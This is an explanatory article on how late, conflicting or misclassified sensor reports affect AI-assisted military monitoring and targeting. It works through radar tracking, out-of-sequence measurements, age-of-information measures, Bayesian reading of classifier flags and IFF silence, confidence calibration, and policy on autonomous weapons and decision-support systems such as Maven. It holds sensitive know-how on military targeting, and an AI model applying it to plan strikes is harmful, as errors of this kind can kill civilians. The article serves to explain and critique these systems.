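# Acting on late, conflicting or misclassified sensor reports in AI-assisted military monitoring

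## How reports travel from sensor to decision, and where they go wrong

In military monitoring, armed forces continuously watch airspace, sea, land and orbit to decide whether anything there calls for a response. They use radar, cameras, satellites, intercepted signals and human observers. The people who decide rarely observe the object themselves. They work from reports, such as a symbol on an air defence officer's screen, a message to an early-warning officer that a satellite has registered the heat of a launch, or a database entry used by a targeting analyst. A report can be old, misidentify an object, or conflict with another report about the same object.

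Officers have received sensor data through software since the 1950s. In recent years that software has included machine learning programs, which derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Whether such software reduces errors or amplifies them is still in dispute. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn against judging the systems by their name, because words like "support" and "assist" presuppose a benefit. They write that in many instances the systems appear to diminish the human role.

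### One aircraft, followed through the chain

In this example, a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 60 km away, flying straight at the ship at 250 metres per second (900 km/h, roughly an airliner's cruising speed and one a fighter can easily fly at). The captain must decide what to do before the aircraft is 15 km away. It will cover the 45 km to that point in 180 seconds. One in twenty contacts like this is hostile. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real ship or weapon.

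The chain begins when a radar transmits radio pulses and its receiver picks up the echoes. Waves, birds and rain also return echoes, so the receiver discards any signal below a set strength. With a lower threshold, the radar detects aircraft earlier but also lets through more of these unwanted echoes. Each remaining detection gives only a time, a direction, a distance and perhaps a height.

A single echo does not show the aircraft's course. If the antenna turns once every four seconds, the aircraft moves one kilometre between looks. Tracking software predicts where it should be at the next look, searches a small region around that point, and adds any echo it finds there to the same record, called a track. Deciding which track a new echo belongs to is called data association. When two aircraft cross, an echo from one can fall in the region predicted for the other. The software may then swap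 the tracks, attaching whatever the crew had learned about each aircraft to the wrong one.

Next, a person or a program classifies the object as an airliner, fighter, helicopter or missile, based on its speed, height, route, radio emissions and any answer to an identification query. Even a correct classification does not show intent, since a fighter may belong to an ally or to a rival on a routine patrol.

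Sensor fusion then combines the ship's own track with reports from other ships, aircraft or civil flight data, though in many systems this happens earlier, before anyone assigns a class. Fusion depends on clocks and coordinates that agree. If a partner ship's clock is four seconds off, the two ships report the same aircraft at positions a kilometre apart, and the software may display it as two aircraft.

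The result reaches the officer as a symbol, a ranking or a recommended action. Much of the uncertainty has usually been lost by then, because a red symbol looks the same whether the evidence was weak or overwhelming, unless the designers made the difference visible. The officer weighs the result against other information, such as orders, the political situation and what the aircraft has done in the last minute, and then may issue a radio warning, change course, ask for a fighter to go and look, or fire a missile. The officer can also choose to wait, but waiting uses up the 180 seconds.

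### Late, misnamed, contradictory

Suppose a patrol plane reports an approaching aircraft at 50 km, and the message takes 20 seconds to reach the ship. By then the aircraft is at 45 km. The report was accurate when the patrol crew sent it. The error comes from the report's age, which is the time between an observation and the action taken on it.

A report can be up to date but misclassify an aircraft. The software may have the aircraft's position right to within metres, updated a second ago, and still label an airliner as a fighter. Faster links and more precise position data do not correct this error.

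Two reports conflict if, for example, the ship's radar shows the aircraft descending while a partner's data show it climbing. One report may be wrong, or both may be right but describe two different aircraft, or the same aircraft at different times. In the last case, the underlying problem is a late report. Crews can see that two reports conflict, whereas a single late or misclassified report looks just like a good one. But software that merges the conflicting reports into one track can remove the only visible sign of a problem.

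### False alarms, missed detections and the identification query

All three faults can lead to either a false alarm, which is calling a harmless object a threat, or a missed detection, which is failing to identify a real threat. Out of 1,000 contacts like the one in the example, 50 are hostile and 950 are not. Treating every contact as hostile would catch all 50 attackers but raise 950 false alarms, while treating none as hostile would raise no false alarms but miss all 50. Any usable rule falls between these extremes, and shifting it to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other unless the crew also gets better evidence. The share of hostile contacts before any particular report comes in, here one in twenty, is called the base rate.

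One standard piece of evidence is identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Civil transponders reply with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control, usually with the aircraft's altitude. Military transponders can also answer an encrypted query with a reply that only a holder of the current keys can produce. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A civil reply is weaker evidence, because a hostile pilot can also carry a civil transponder.

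Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment cannot identify a foe, despite its name, and a missing reply is hard to interpret. The crew may have switched the transponder off to hide, but it may also be broken or loaded with the wrong keys, the aircraft's own body may be blocking the antenna during a turn, or the aircraft may never have carried a transponder. An airliner will never answer the encrypted query because it holds no military keys. Even a valid reply can mislead if the software attaches it to the wrong track.

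### What decision-support systems do

Computers were already handling part of this chain in the late 1950s. The American air defence network SAGE took in reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, formed tracks automatically, and showed operators which defences within range could make an intercept. The operators then gave the order. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, SAGE could later send updates to the firing units with no person in between.

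SAGE in its original form was a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, fuses, classifies or ranks information and recommends a judgment or action to the person who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines these systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. Its definition appears in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel.

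Today's versions cover more of the chain. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions. The software takes in many kinds of data and keeps them in one continuously updated store. It generates information suited to each user's job, so an air defender sees airborne objects that might pose a threat alongside the friendly units able to intercept them. It lets users build their own displays, shares its picture with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with older military systems, so people don't have to retype it, which is slow and error-prone. It also automates steps that carry out a decision. For example, the Maven Smart System, the best-known American system of this kind, sends fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

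The kind of error to expect depends on how the software reaches its output. Older systems follow fixed rules, so the same input always yields the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system instead labels an object a missile based on how closely it matches the objects labelled as missiles in its training data. This lets it handle cases for which nobody could write a rule, but it also makes the reasons for a label harder to see and, as the ICRC points out, failures harder to anticipate in testing.

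Systems also differ in how much one output contains. The ICRC contrasts a system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that identifies it as an enemy tank with 85% confidence, labels it a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The second output combines a classification, a threat assessment and a choice of weapon. Where separate people once handled those steps, each could have stopped an earlier mistake. The ICRC worries that the person at the end can now only accept or reject the whole output.

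In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that gives its users more information. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, and each entry includes its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target, learns that it is about to move, and asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The system offers one, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of the harm. The people deciding have plenty of information to question, but they are still choosing from a list that the software produced, and it is hard for them to ask about a target or a doubt that the software left out.

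### Where advice stops and the weapon selects

A decision-support system produces advice, or steps that a person must approve before they are carried out. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the US Defense Department's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon that selects and engages targets unless an officer stops it is therefore autonomous, while one that needs an officer's approval before firing at a given target is not.

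Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot, a land-based air defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships, have been able since the 1980s to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators activate that mode. With the mode off, the computers advise a crew. Both modes can use the same tracks and labels, with the same errors, but only with the automatic mode off does someone have to agree before the weapon fires.

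The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided their targets are objects and not people. The directive covers only weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that this leaves out the software that generates target recommendations.

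Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes humans as initiating actions now and AI as initiating them in the future, while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Officials are also revising the 2023 directive, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites the Washington Post. The same article reports that American and Russian negotiators at UN talks in Geneva removed a draft rule requiring a person to check AI-identified targets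 before a strike. In November 2026, states gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Fast settings and slow ones

In air defence, the whole chain runs in seconds or minutes. Missile warning allows little more time. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and a missile from a submarine close offshore for much less. Detection, confirmation and consultation must all happen within that flight time. The data are fresh, but there is little time to question them, which makes it tempting to rely on the machine more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias).

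Whether faster software helps catch errors depends on how people use the time it saves. The ICRC cites some estimates of target search and analysis shrinking from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Suppose a program cuts one step in the ship's 180 seconds from 60 seconds to 10. The crew can use the 50 seconds saved to check the aircraft again, which gives them more time to discover a mistaken label. If the captain instead fires 50 seconds earlier, they have no more time to discover it than before.

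Target databases and satellite imagery work on a scale of days to years. The standard American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours. In the timetable Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, staff finish the prioritised target list 36 hours before the 24-hour day of flying begins. If staff last checked a fact when the list closed, that check is between 36 and 60 hours old when the aircraft arrives, even if everything goes to plan. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. Staff have also kept much of the target information in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call "almost impossible to keep up to date".

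The entries behind such a list can be far older. If an analyst correctly recorded a building as an arms depot six years ago and it has since become a clinic, the entry is a stale record, because the database does not update itself when a building's use changes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to replace the spreadsheets with a single shared system, which would eliminate conflicting versions. But unless someone has rechecked the building, that system would also send the six-year-old entry to every command at once.

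## Checking how old a report is and whether it still holds

The arms depot entry in the target database had six years to become outdated, while the position in the patrol plane's message was off by 5 km after 20 seconds. To judge how reliable either report still is, a user needs to know when someone last observed the object and how fast it can change.

### The timestamps a report needs

Suppose the patrol plane's radar detects the aircraft at 12:00:00. The plane's computer turns the echo into a position at 12:00:03, the ship receives the message at 12:00:18, and the symbol appears on the captain's screen at 12:00:20. A complete report includes all four times. The ship needs the detection time to work out where the aircraft is now, and the other times show where the delay arose. Here the radio link took 15 of the 20 seconds, so a faster computer on the patrol plane would hardly help. If the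 screen shows only 12:00:20, a report that is 20 seconds old looks new, and nobody can correct for the delay.

The age displayed for a report can understate how old its data is, as has happened in civil cockpits. American pilots can receive a weather map that a provider assembles from many ground radars. The display counts the map's age from the moment of assembly, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Alerts Pilots on Weather Radar Display Problem* (2012), and a newly assembled map may hold no new data from some of the radars. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes an accident that killed a pilot and four passengers. The last three maps the pilot received should have displayed an age of one minute, but the weather on them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. NTSB (2012), the US transport accident investigator, warned that in extreme cases the oldest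 data can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates.

A fused air picture with a single timestamp can hide old data in the same way. The remedy is to keep an age for each track and for each piece of information within it. A standard format for exchanging tracks already has room for these ages. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *ASTERIX CAT062* lists fields for "System Track UpdateAges" and "Track Data Ages". These fields help only if the sending system fills them in and the display uses them.

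Civil aviation rules also limit the delay at the source. eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, the US rule for aircraft that broadcast their own position, allows at most 2.0 seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it. The aircraft must correct for all but 0.6 seconds of that delay by calculating how far it has moved. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft travels 150 metres in 0.6 seconds. In Europe, a companion rule to EASA's *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate* allows 1.5 seconds, counted from the "time of applicability", the moment for which the position is valid. These limits apply only up to the aircraft's antenna, and every later link, fusion program and display can add delay.

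### A wrong clock at Dhahran

A timestamp is useful only if the clock that produced it is accurate. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

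The Patriot's tracking software, like the ship's, searched only a small region, called the range gate, around the missile's predicted position. It predicted that position from the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The internal clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted that count into a decimal number using only 24 bits. The error grew with the count, which kept rising for as long as the battery stayed on.

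After 8 hours, the clock error was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 55 metres. After 20 hours, the error was 0.0687 seconds and the shift was 137 metres. Beyond about 20 hours, the Scud would fall outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by a third of a second and its range gate by 687 metres.

The Army had received Israeli data showing the shift two weeks before the attack. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared causing a shutdown. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for 8 hours or more at a time, so when they warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", they gave no number of hours, though extrapolating from the Israeli data gives about 20. Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented any large shift, and a restart took 60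 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### How position error grows with age

The 5 km error in the patrol plane's report is the aircraft's speed multiplied by the report's age. When the report also gives course and speed, software can move the symbol forward by that distance and remove most of the error. But this correction doesn't account for any turn or change of speed since the report. An unknown acceleration *a*, in any direction, puts the aircraft ½*at*² away from its predicted position after *t* seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, roughly the sideways acceleration of an airliner in a firm banked turn, the error after 20 seconds is ½ × 5 × 20² = 1,000 metres.

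The reported speed may also be slightly wrong. The US broadcast rule requires velocity accuracy better than 10 metres per second, so the table uses 10 as an upper limit.

| Age of report | Distance flown | Error from a 10 m/s velocity mistake | Error from an unknown 5 m/s² acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 500 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 10 s | 2,500 m | 100 m | 250 m |
| 20 s | 5,000 m | 200 m | 1,000 m |
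| 40 s | 10,000 m | 400 m | 4,000 m |

After the first four seconds, the unknown acceleration matters more than the velocity error. Doubling the report's age quadruples the radius of the area where the aircraft might be and multiplies the area by sixteen. In crowded airspace, a second aircraft may well be inside that area. The software may then attach the old report to the second aircraft's track, which is a worse error than misplacing the first aircraft.

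Some errors stop growing as a report ages. A patrol aircraft that stays inside a zone 20 km across is never more than 20 km from its last reported position. In *Age of Information*, Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020) distinguish more generally between stable systems, where the estimation error levels off as the data age, and unstable ones, where it grows exponentially.

### Reports that arrive out of order

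By the time the patrol plane's 12:00:00 observation reaches the screen, the ship's own radar has detected the aircraft several more times. Engineers call the late observation an out-of-sequence measurement because the tracking software has already processed a newer one.

Say the ship's track now puts the aircraft at 45.0 km, the late report puts it at 50.4 km, and the software gives the report a weight of one quarter. If it treats the report as current, it shifts the track by a quarter of 5.4 km, to 46.35 km. An aircraft flying towards the ship appears to have jumped backwards by more than a kilometre. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists such jumps among the effects of this mistake, along with a distorted estimate of the uncertainty. The right comparison is with where the track had the aircraft at 12:00:00, which was 50.0 km. The two differ by only 0.4 km, and the same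 weight moves the present estimate by 100 metres. (In practice the weight should also fall as the report gets older.)

In a 2004 conference paper, Lanzkron, an engineer who had built these methods into two working trackers, described four ways to handle a late report. The tracker can discard it, reprocess the history with the report in its proper place, correct the current estimate directly, or hold newer reports back until the late one arrives. Holding reports back gives a complete picture of the past but leaves the crew with a poor picture of the present, so it is worth doing only if they can wait.

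Discarding a late report takes no computing time. MathWorks' *Introduction to Out-of-Sequence Measurement Handling*, documentation for a widely used engineering package, describes it as a good choice when updates are frequent, since the next one soon makes up for the loss. When updates are infrequent, the estimate becomes less accurate and the software may attach reports to the wrong tracks. A late report may also contain more than a position. If the patrol crew identified the aircraft by sight as an airliner, that identification is still useful after the position has expired, but a tracker that discards the whole message loses both.

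In *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements*, García-Fernández and Yi (2021) measured how much accuracy is lost by discarding late scans. They simulated 19 objects that appeared and vanished over 120 radar-like scans, and gave every fifth scan a random delay averaging one step. Over 100 runs, their best tracker had an error score of 3.44 when it discarded late scans and 3.10 when it processed them. The part of the score due to false targets fell from 1.37 to 0.75, mostly because the late scans showed more accurately when one of the objects had first appeared. Computing time rose from 11.3 to 12.3 seconds a run. A simpler tracker that processed late scans took 3.0 seconds and scored 3.42, about the same as the best tracker without them, though it missed more targets. The delays were short and the scene was small, so the gain may be different in a busy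 air picture.

Reprocessing gives the best answer possible from everything received so far, if the computer can keep up. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a racing car whose software stores a snapshot of its tracks and measurements after each cycle. When a late measurement arrives, the software returns to the last snapshot from before it was taken, inserts the measurement, and replays everything that followed. This takes memory and repeated computation, so designers limit how far back the software will go. The fusion filter in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) also corrects from stored states, and discards anything too old.

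The remaining choice is to correct the current estimate without a replay. The software works backwards from the present to estimate where the aircraft was at the time of the late observation (retrodiction), compares the two, and carries the difference forward. Working backwards is harder than predicting, for a reason that Bar-Shalom (2000), in *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking*, explains. In a forward prediction,

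present state = (motion rule × past state) + random disturbance,

and the disturbance, such as a gust or a small manoeuvre, has nothing to do with where the aircraft started. But the present state already includes the disturbance's effect. If the aircraft is now further left than expected, something probably pushed it left, and a backward calculation has to allow for that. An earlier method ignored the disturbance, in effect assuming that the aircraft had flown exactly as modelled, and later ones accounted for it only in part. Bar-Shalom derived the exact correction.

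A correction is exact, however, only if the model's assumptions hold. Lanzkron warned that the published approximations rely on assumptions about the tracker's state that typically fail when delays are long. That is also when a correction matters most. In *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026), Draves, Ahmed and colleagues simulate satellites that track aircraft together, with reports arriving out of order. They use a 2012 method by Zhang and Bar-Shalom that revises the stored history as well as the present estimate. In the simplest (linear) case, the history eventually matches the one that on-time reports would have produced.

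### Measuring freshness

A commander who wants to know whether the picture as a whole is fresh enough can use a measure called age of information. Yates and colleagues define it as

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *t* is the time now and *u*(*t*) is the timestamp of the freshest report received so far. The age rises by one second every second, then drops when a newer report arrives. If the patrol plane observes the aircraft every 30 seconds and each message takes 20 seconds to arrive, the age swings between 20 and 50 seconds and averages 35.

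If the gaps between observations instead alternate between 10 and 50 seconds, the number of reports and the delay of each stay the same, but the average age rises to about 42 seconds and the peak to 70, because more of the time falls in the long gaps. *Information Latency* (2026), an economics paper, makes the general point that neither average delay nor average update frequency is enough to describe how good an information system is.

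Sending reports more often can make the receiver's information older. If a radio link needs 2 seconds per message and a sender transmits every 1.5 seconds, each message waits half a second longer than the one before, and the hundredth waits about 50 seconds. If the sender slows to one message every 2 seconds, no queue forms and the age of the latest report received stays between 2 and 4 seconds. Yates and colleagues describe this effect in general terms, noting that a sender who fully uses a link can leave the receiver with reports that have been delayed in a backlog.

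The newest report is not always the most informative. It may have arrived last but been observed earlier, or it may be a blurred image that adds little to a sharp one taken a minute before. An older report can also be a better guide when movement repeats. If an aircraft circles a fixed route every four minutes and a crew has only old positions, the one from four minutes ago is a good guess at where the aircraft is now, while the one from two minutes ago is on the opposite side of the circuit. *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) works out when older data can be more useful. If the latest state contains nearly everything useful for predicting the next one (a nearly Markov process), prediction error never falls as data get older. Far from that condition, the error can rise and fall repeatedly.

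A report's age also keeps growing when nothing has changed. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) argues that the ordinary measure therefore penalises a receiver whose information is still correct, and proposes measuring how long the information has been wrong, which is closer to what matters for a targeting database. Staff can't calculate this from timestamps alone, because it requires knowing the true situation, so they have to estimate it from how often such records become wrong.

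### Programs that learn to act on old observations

Trackers correct an estimate and leave the action to someone else, while reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, produces a policy, a rule that chooses the actions itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes the basic problem that the policy receives the state of the world from some steps ago but chooses an action that takes effect in the present. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds up the delays in observing, choosing and carrying out an action, because only the total matters for the decision. On the ship, if a message takes 20 seconds to arrive, discussion takes 10 seconds and carrying out the order takes 5, the information behind the action is 35 seconds old when the action takes effect.

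*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to give the policy the last observed state and every action it has taken since. In theory, this gives the policy all the relevant information available despite the delay. But with five possible actions and a delay of 20 steps, each observed state has about 95 trillion possible action histories, far too many to learn one by one. A record of the ship's own actions also doesn't show what the other pilot did.

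*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes training a policy to move simulated bodies under different fixed delays, with and without random noise in the actions. Without noise, delay caused a large initial drop in performance, but lengthening it did little further harm. With noise, performance kept falling as the delay grew. A test in which simulated aircraft fly predictably would therefore make a delayed policy look better than it is.

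Two recent approaches reduce the harm from delayed observations. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) uses late information during training to judge which actions were good, while the policy receives only delayed observations, and reports better learning. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which studies robots, proves that if delay reduces an ideal policy's performance only slightly, it will not reduce the learned policy's performance by much more. Air defence is a harder setting than robotics because a hostile pilot may manoeuvre to exploit the delay.

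### Labels that go out of date over years

A building doesn't move, but its label can still go stale. Suppose that sites change use at a steady rate *μ*, independently of one another. In any short period the share of labels still correct shrinks in proportion to *μ*, so after *t* years the share still correct is e^(−*μt*), and

probability that the label is wrong = 1 − e^(−*μt*).

If 2% of sites change use each year, a seven-year-old label is wrong with probability 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13%. Seven years is realistic because the imagery in the Minab case in Iran was that old. García-Fernández and Yi use the same formula for how long a moving target stays in view, with a rate of 0.02 per second instead of per year. In their simulation, a seven-second-old sighting has the same 13% chance of describing a target that is no longer in view.

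The formula assumes that the label was initially right. If analysts mislabel 5% of sites at the start and no later change makes a wrong label right, the probability of error after seven years is about 17%. The 2% rate is only an illustration, and staff could measure the real rate by rechecking a random sample of old labels. If 30 of 500 three-year-old labels had become wrong, the rate would be −ln(0.94)/3, or about 2.1% a year.

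Turning the formula round gives a re-check interval. To keep the probability of error below a tolerated level *ε*, somebody must look again within

*T* = −ln(1 − *ε*)/*μ*.

At 2% a year and a tolerance of 5% for each entry, *T* is about 2.6 years, or about 3,900 checks a year for 10,000 sites. A tolerance of 1% shortens the interval to six months. Applying the 5% tolerance to the average of the list instead would stretch the interval to about 5.2 years, but an entry due for its check would then have nearly a 10% chance of being wrong. The average is the wrong figure for deciding whether to strike a site, because that decision relies on a single entry.

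Using a single rate for all sites is misleading in a similar way. If 900 of 1,000 sites change at 1% a year and the other 100 at 11%, the average is still 2%. After seven years, though, about 7% of the slow group's labels are wrong, compared with 54% of the fast group's. Checking every site at the 2.6-year interval would be more often than necessary for the slow group, while a quarter of the fast group's labels would become wrong between checks. For a 5% tolerance, the fast group needs a check about every five and a half months and the slow group one every five years.

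Rates also change with events. When a war begins, armies leave their barracks and civilians shelter in new places, so a rate measured in peacetime becomes far too low within days. An analyst should then check what has happened near the site since the last look and shorten the interval, regardless of the formula's result. The tolerance should also be lower where a mistake could kill civilians.

### Signs that the dating has failed

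A motionless symbol may be a hovering helicopter or a track that has stopped receiving reports. The age of the last observation distinguishes the two. If the software keeps moving the symbol along its last known course after detections stop, the loss is harder to notice because the track still appears to be updating normally. After three missed radar looks, or 12 seconds, an aircraft accelerating at 5 metres per second squared could be 360 metres from its symbol.

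A track can also drift slowly while reports are still coming in. In the satellite simulation by Draves and colleagues, one track drifted near the end because the software had discarded most of the satellite tracks for that aircraft, and views from a single direction could no longer fix its distance.

If a track jumps backwards along its own course, the system has probably treated a late report as new, though a swap between two tracks can look similar. Two symbols on the same course, one a fixed distance behind the other, suggest that two sensors' clocks are out of sync. If the gap widens when the aircraft speeds up, a clock error is a more likely cause than a misaligned radar. An extra symbol may also come from a late report that matched no existing track, in which case MathWorks' software starts a new one.

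A missing observation date is the clearest warning that a database label may be out of date. A "last modified" date is no substitute, because correcting a spelling mistake resets it even if nobody has looked at the building again. Analysts should treat a label with no observation date as being of unknown age and due for a check. They should also be suspicious when a thousand entries share one date, which is probably the day somebody imported the file.

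## Working out how much a classification proves

Suppose the ship's software flags the approaching aircraft as hostile. How much the flag proves depends on how often the software flags real attackers, how often it flags harmless aircraft, and how likely the aircraft was to be hostile before the flag appeared. Even a perfect detection rate wouldn't be enough on its own to show that the aircraft is hostile.

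### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure a classifier, testers run it on contacts whose identity they already know and count the results in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose the ship's classifier catches 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 10% of all others. If one contact in twenty is hostile, as before, 10,000 contacts come out like this:

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
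|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Not hostile | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

There are 25 missed detections and 950 false alarms. Of the 1,425 flagged aircraft, 475 are hostile, so a flagged aircraft has a one-in-three chance of being an attacker. That is far below 95% because harmless aircraft outnumber attackers nineteen to one, so flagging 10% of them produces twice as many false alarms as correct detections.

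Only 25 of the 8,575 unflagged aircraft, or 0.3%, are hostile. This classifier is therefore much better at ruling attackers out than at confirming them. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. The software classifies 9,025 of the 10,000 contacts correctly, or roughly 90%, while a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and miss every attacker.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

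Bayes' rule gives the same one-in-three chance without a table:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. A 5% chance that the aircraft is hostile means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 9.5 gives 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2.

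The likelihood ratio depends on the classifier and the starting odds depend on the situation, so the same flag can support very different conclusions when the situation changes.

| Base rate of hostile aircraft | Chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |

Some American planners rely on a high base rate of enemy ships to make up for a weak classifier. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson relays the argument that, in a possible Pacific war, any vessel still in a section of sea after merchant ships have had time to leave is an enemy. An algorithm would then only need to detect vessels, not identify them. This reasoning holds if no other ships remain, but a merchant crew that missed the warning would have almost no protection. Manson adds that a navy would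 have to take great care over its own vessels.

Even a correct label can have a low likelihood ratio. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, imagines coalition troops driving a Soviet-era T-72 tank. A model labels the tank hostile with 89% confidence because it looks like the enemy tanks in the training data. If 80% of enemy tanks and 40% of coalition tanks in an area are T-72s, recognising a T-72 with certainty only doubles the odds that the crew is hostile.

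### What a silent transponder proves

The same rule applies when an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF query. If 99% of hostile aircraft give no valid civil or military reply, and 2% of other aircraft also fail to reply, the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Silence then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 5% to about 72%.

If a fault in the ship's own equipment loses the replies of 40% of the harmless aircraft, the captain sees the same blank field, but the likelihood ratio falls to 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. Silence then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile only from 5% to about 12%. A captain who doesn't know about the fault will still put it at 72%.

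Even a suspected fault should change the estimate. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the equipment is losing replies in this way, the expected share of harmless aircraft that are silent is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is then about 47%.

A crew can test for the fault by querying aircraft it already knows to be friendly. If each aircraft's reply fails independently, two or more out of ten would be silent less than 2% of the time with working equipment and about 95% of the time with the fault. The test result should appear on the same screen as the silent contact, because the captain can't interpret the silence without it. Failed equipment was one of the causes when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Navy jet in December 2024, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

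### Testing a confidence score

Many classifiers attach a score to each label, such as "hostile, 0.92". A neural network usually produces these scores by rescaling its raw outputs so that they are all positive and add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but rescaling doesn't involve checking them against what the objects turned out to be.

Testers check whether a score is well calibrated by collecting past contacts with similar scores and counting how many were hostile. If 200 contacts scored about 0.9 and 180 of them were hostile, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 were hostile, a score of 0.9 means about a 60% chance that the contact is hostile, give or take 7 percentage points given the sample size.

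An average over all scores can hide this kind of error. Suppose another 800 contacts scored about 0.1, and 80 of them were hostile, which matches the score. The average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of contacts, is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. That looks good, but the score is still off by 30 percentage points for the contacts that a captain might shoot at. Testers should report calibration separately for high scores.

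Staff can correct a badly calibrated score by fitting a formula to the test results, or by displaying the observed share instead. Either correction can fail if the base rate changes. Developers often train and test on sets with equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, because a program learns little about a class from a few examples. In such a set the starting odds are even, so a calibrated score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1, reflects a likelihood ratio of 9. At sea, where the starting odds are 1 to 19, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. Software can adjust for this automatically if somebody supplies a realistic base rate.

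An article in Small Wars Journal recommends showing operators the uncertainty in the score, for example "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". The aim is right, but that range extends to 107%, and an operator with only seconds to decide has to guess what it means. A count would be clearer, such as "of 200 past contacts with this score, 120 were hostile", shown with the place and season in which testers collected the data.

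### Snow, jungle and missing turrets

A likelihood ratio measured in one place may not hold in another. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes image-recognition models from the American programme that developed the Maven Smart System. Their success rate was 70% in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty yellow ground, but 30% in the Philippines, against thick green jungle. The models later performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson told Bateman that staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, and the models then began to find the tanks on the road to Kyiv. Retraining can work, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the enemy may act before analysts finish labelling them.

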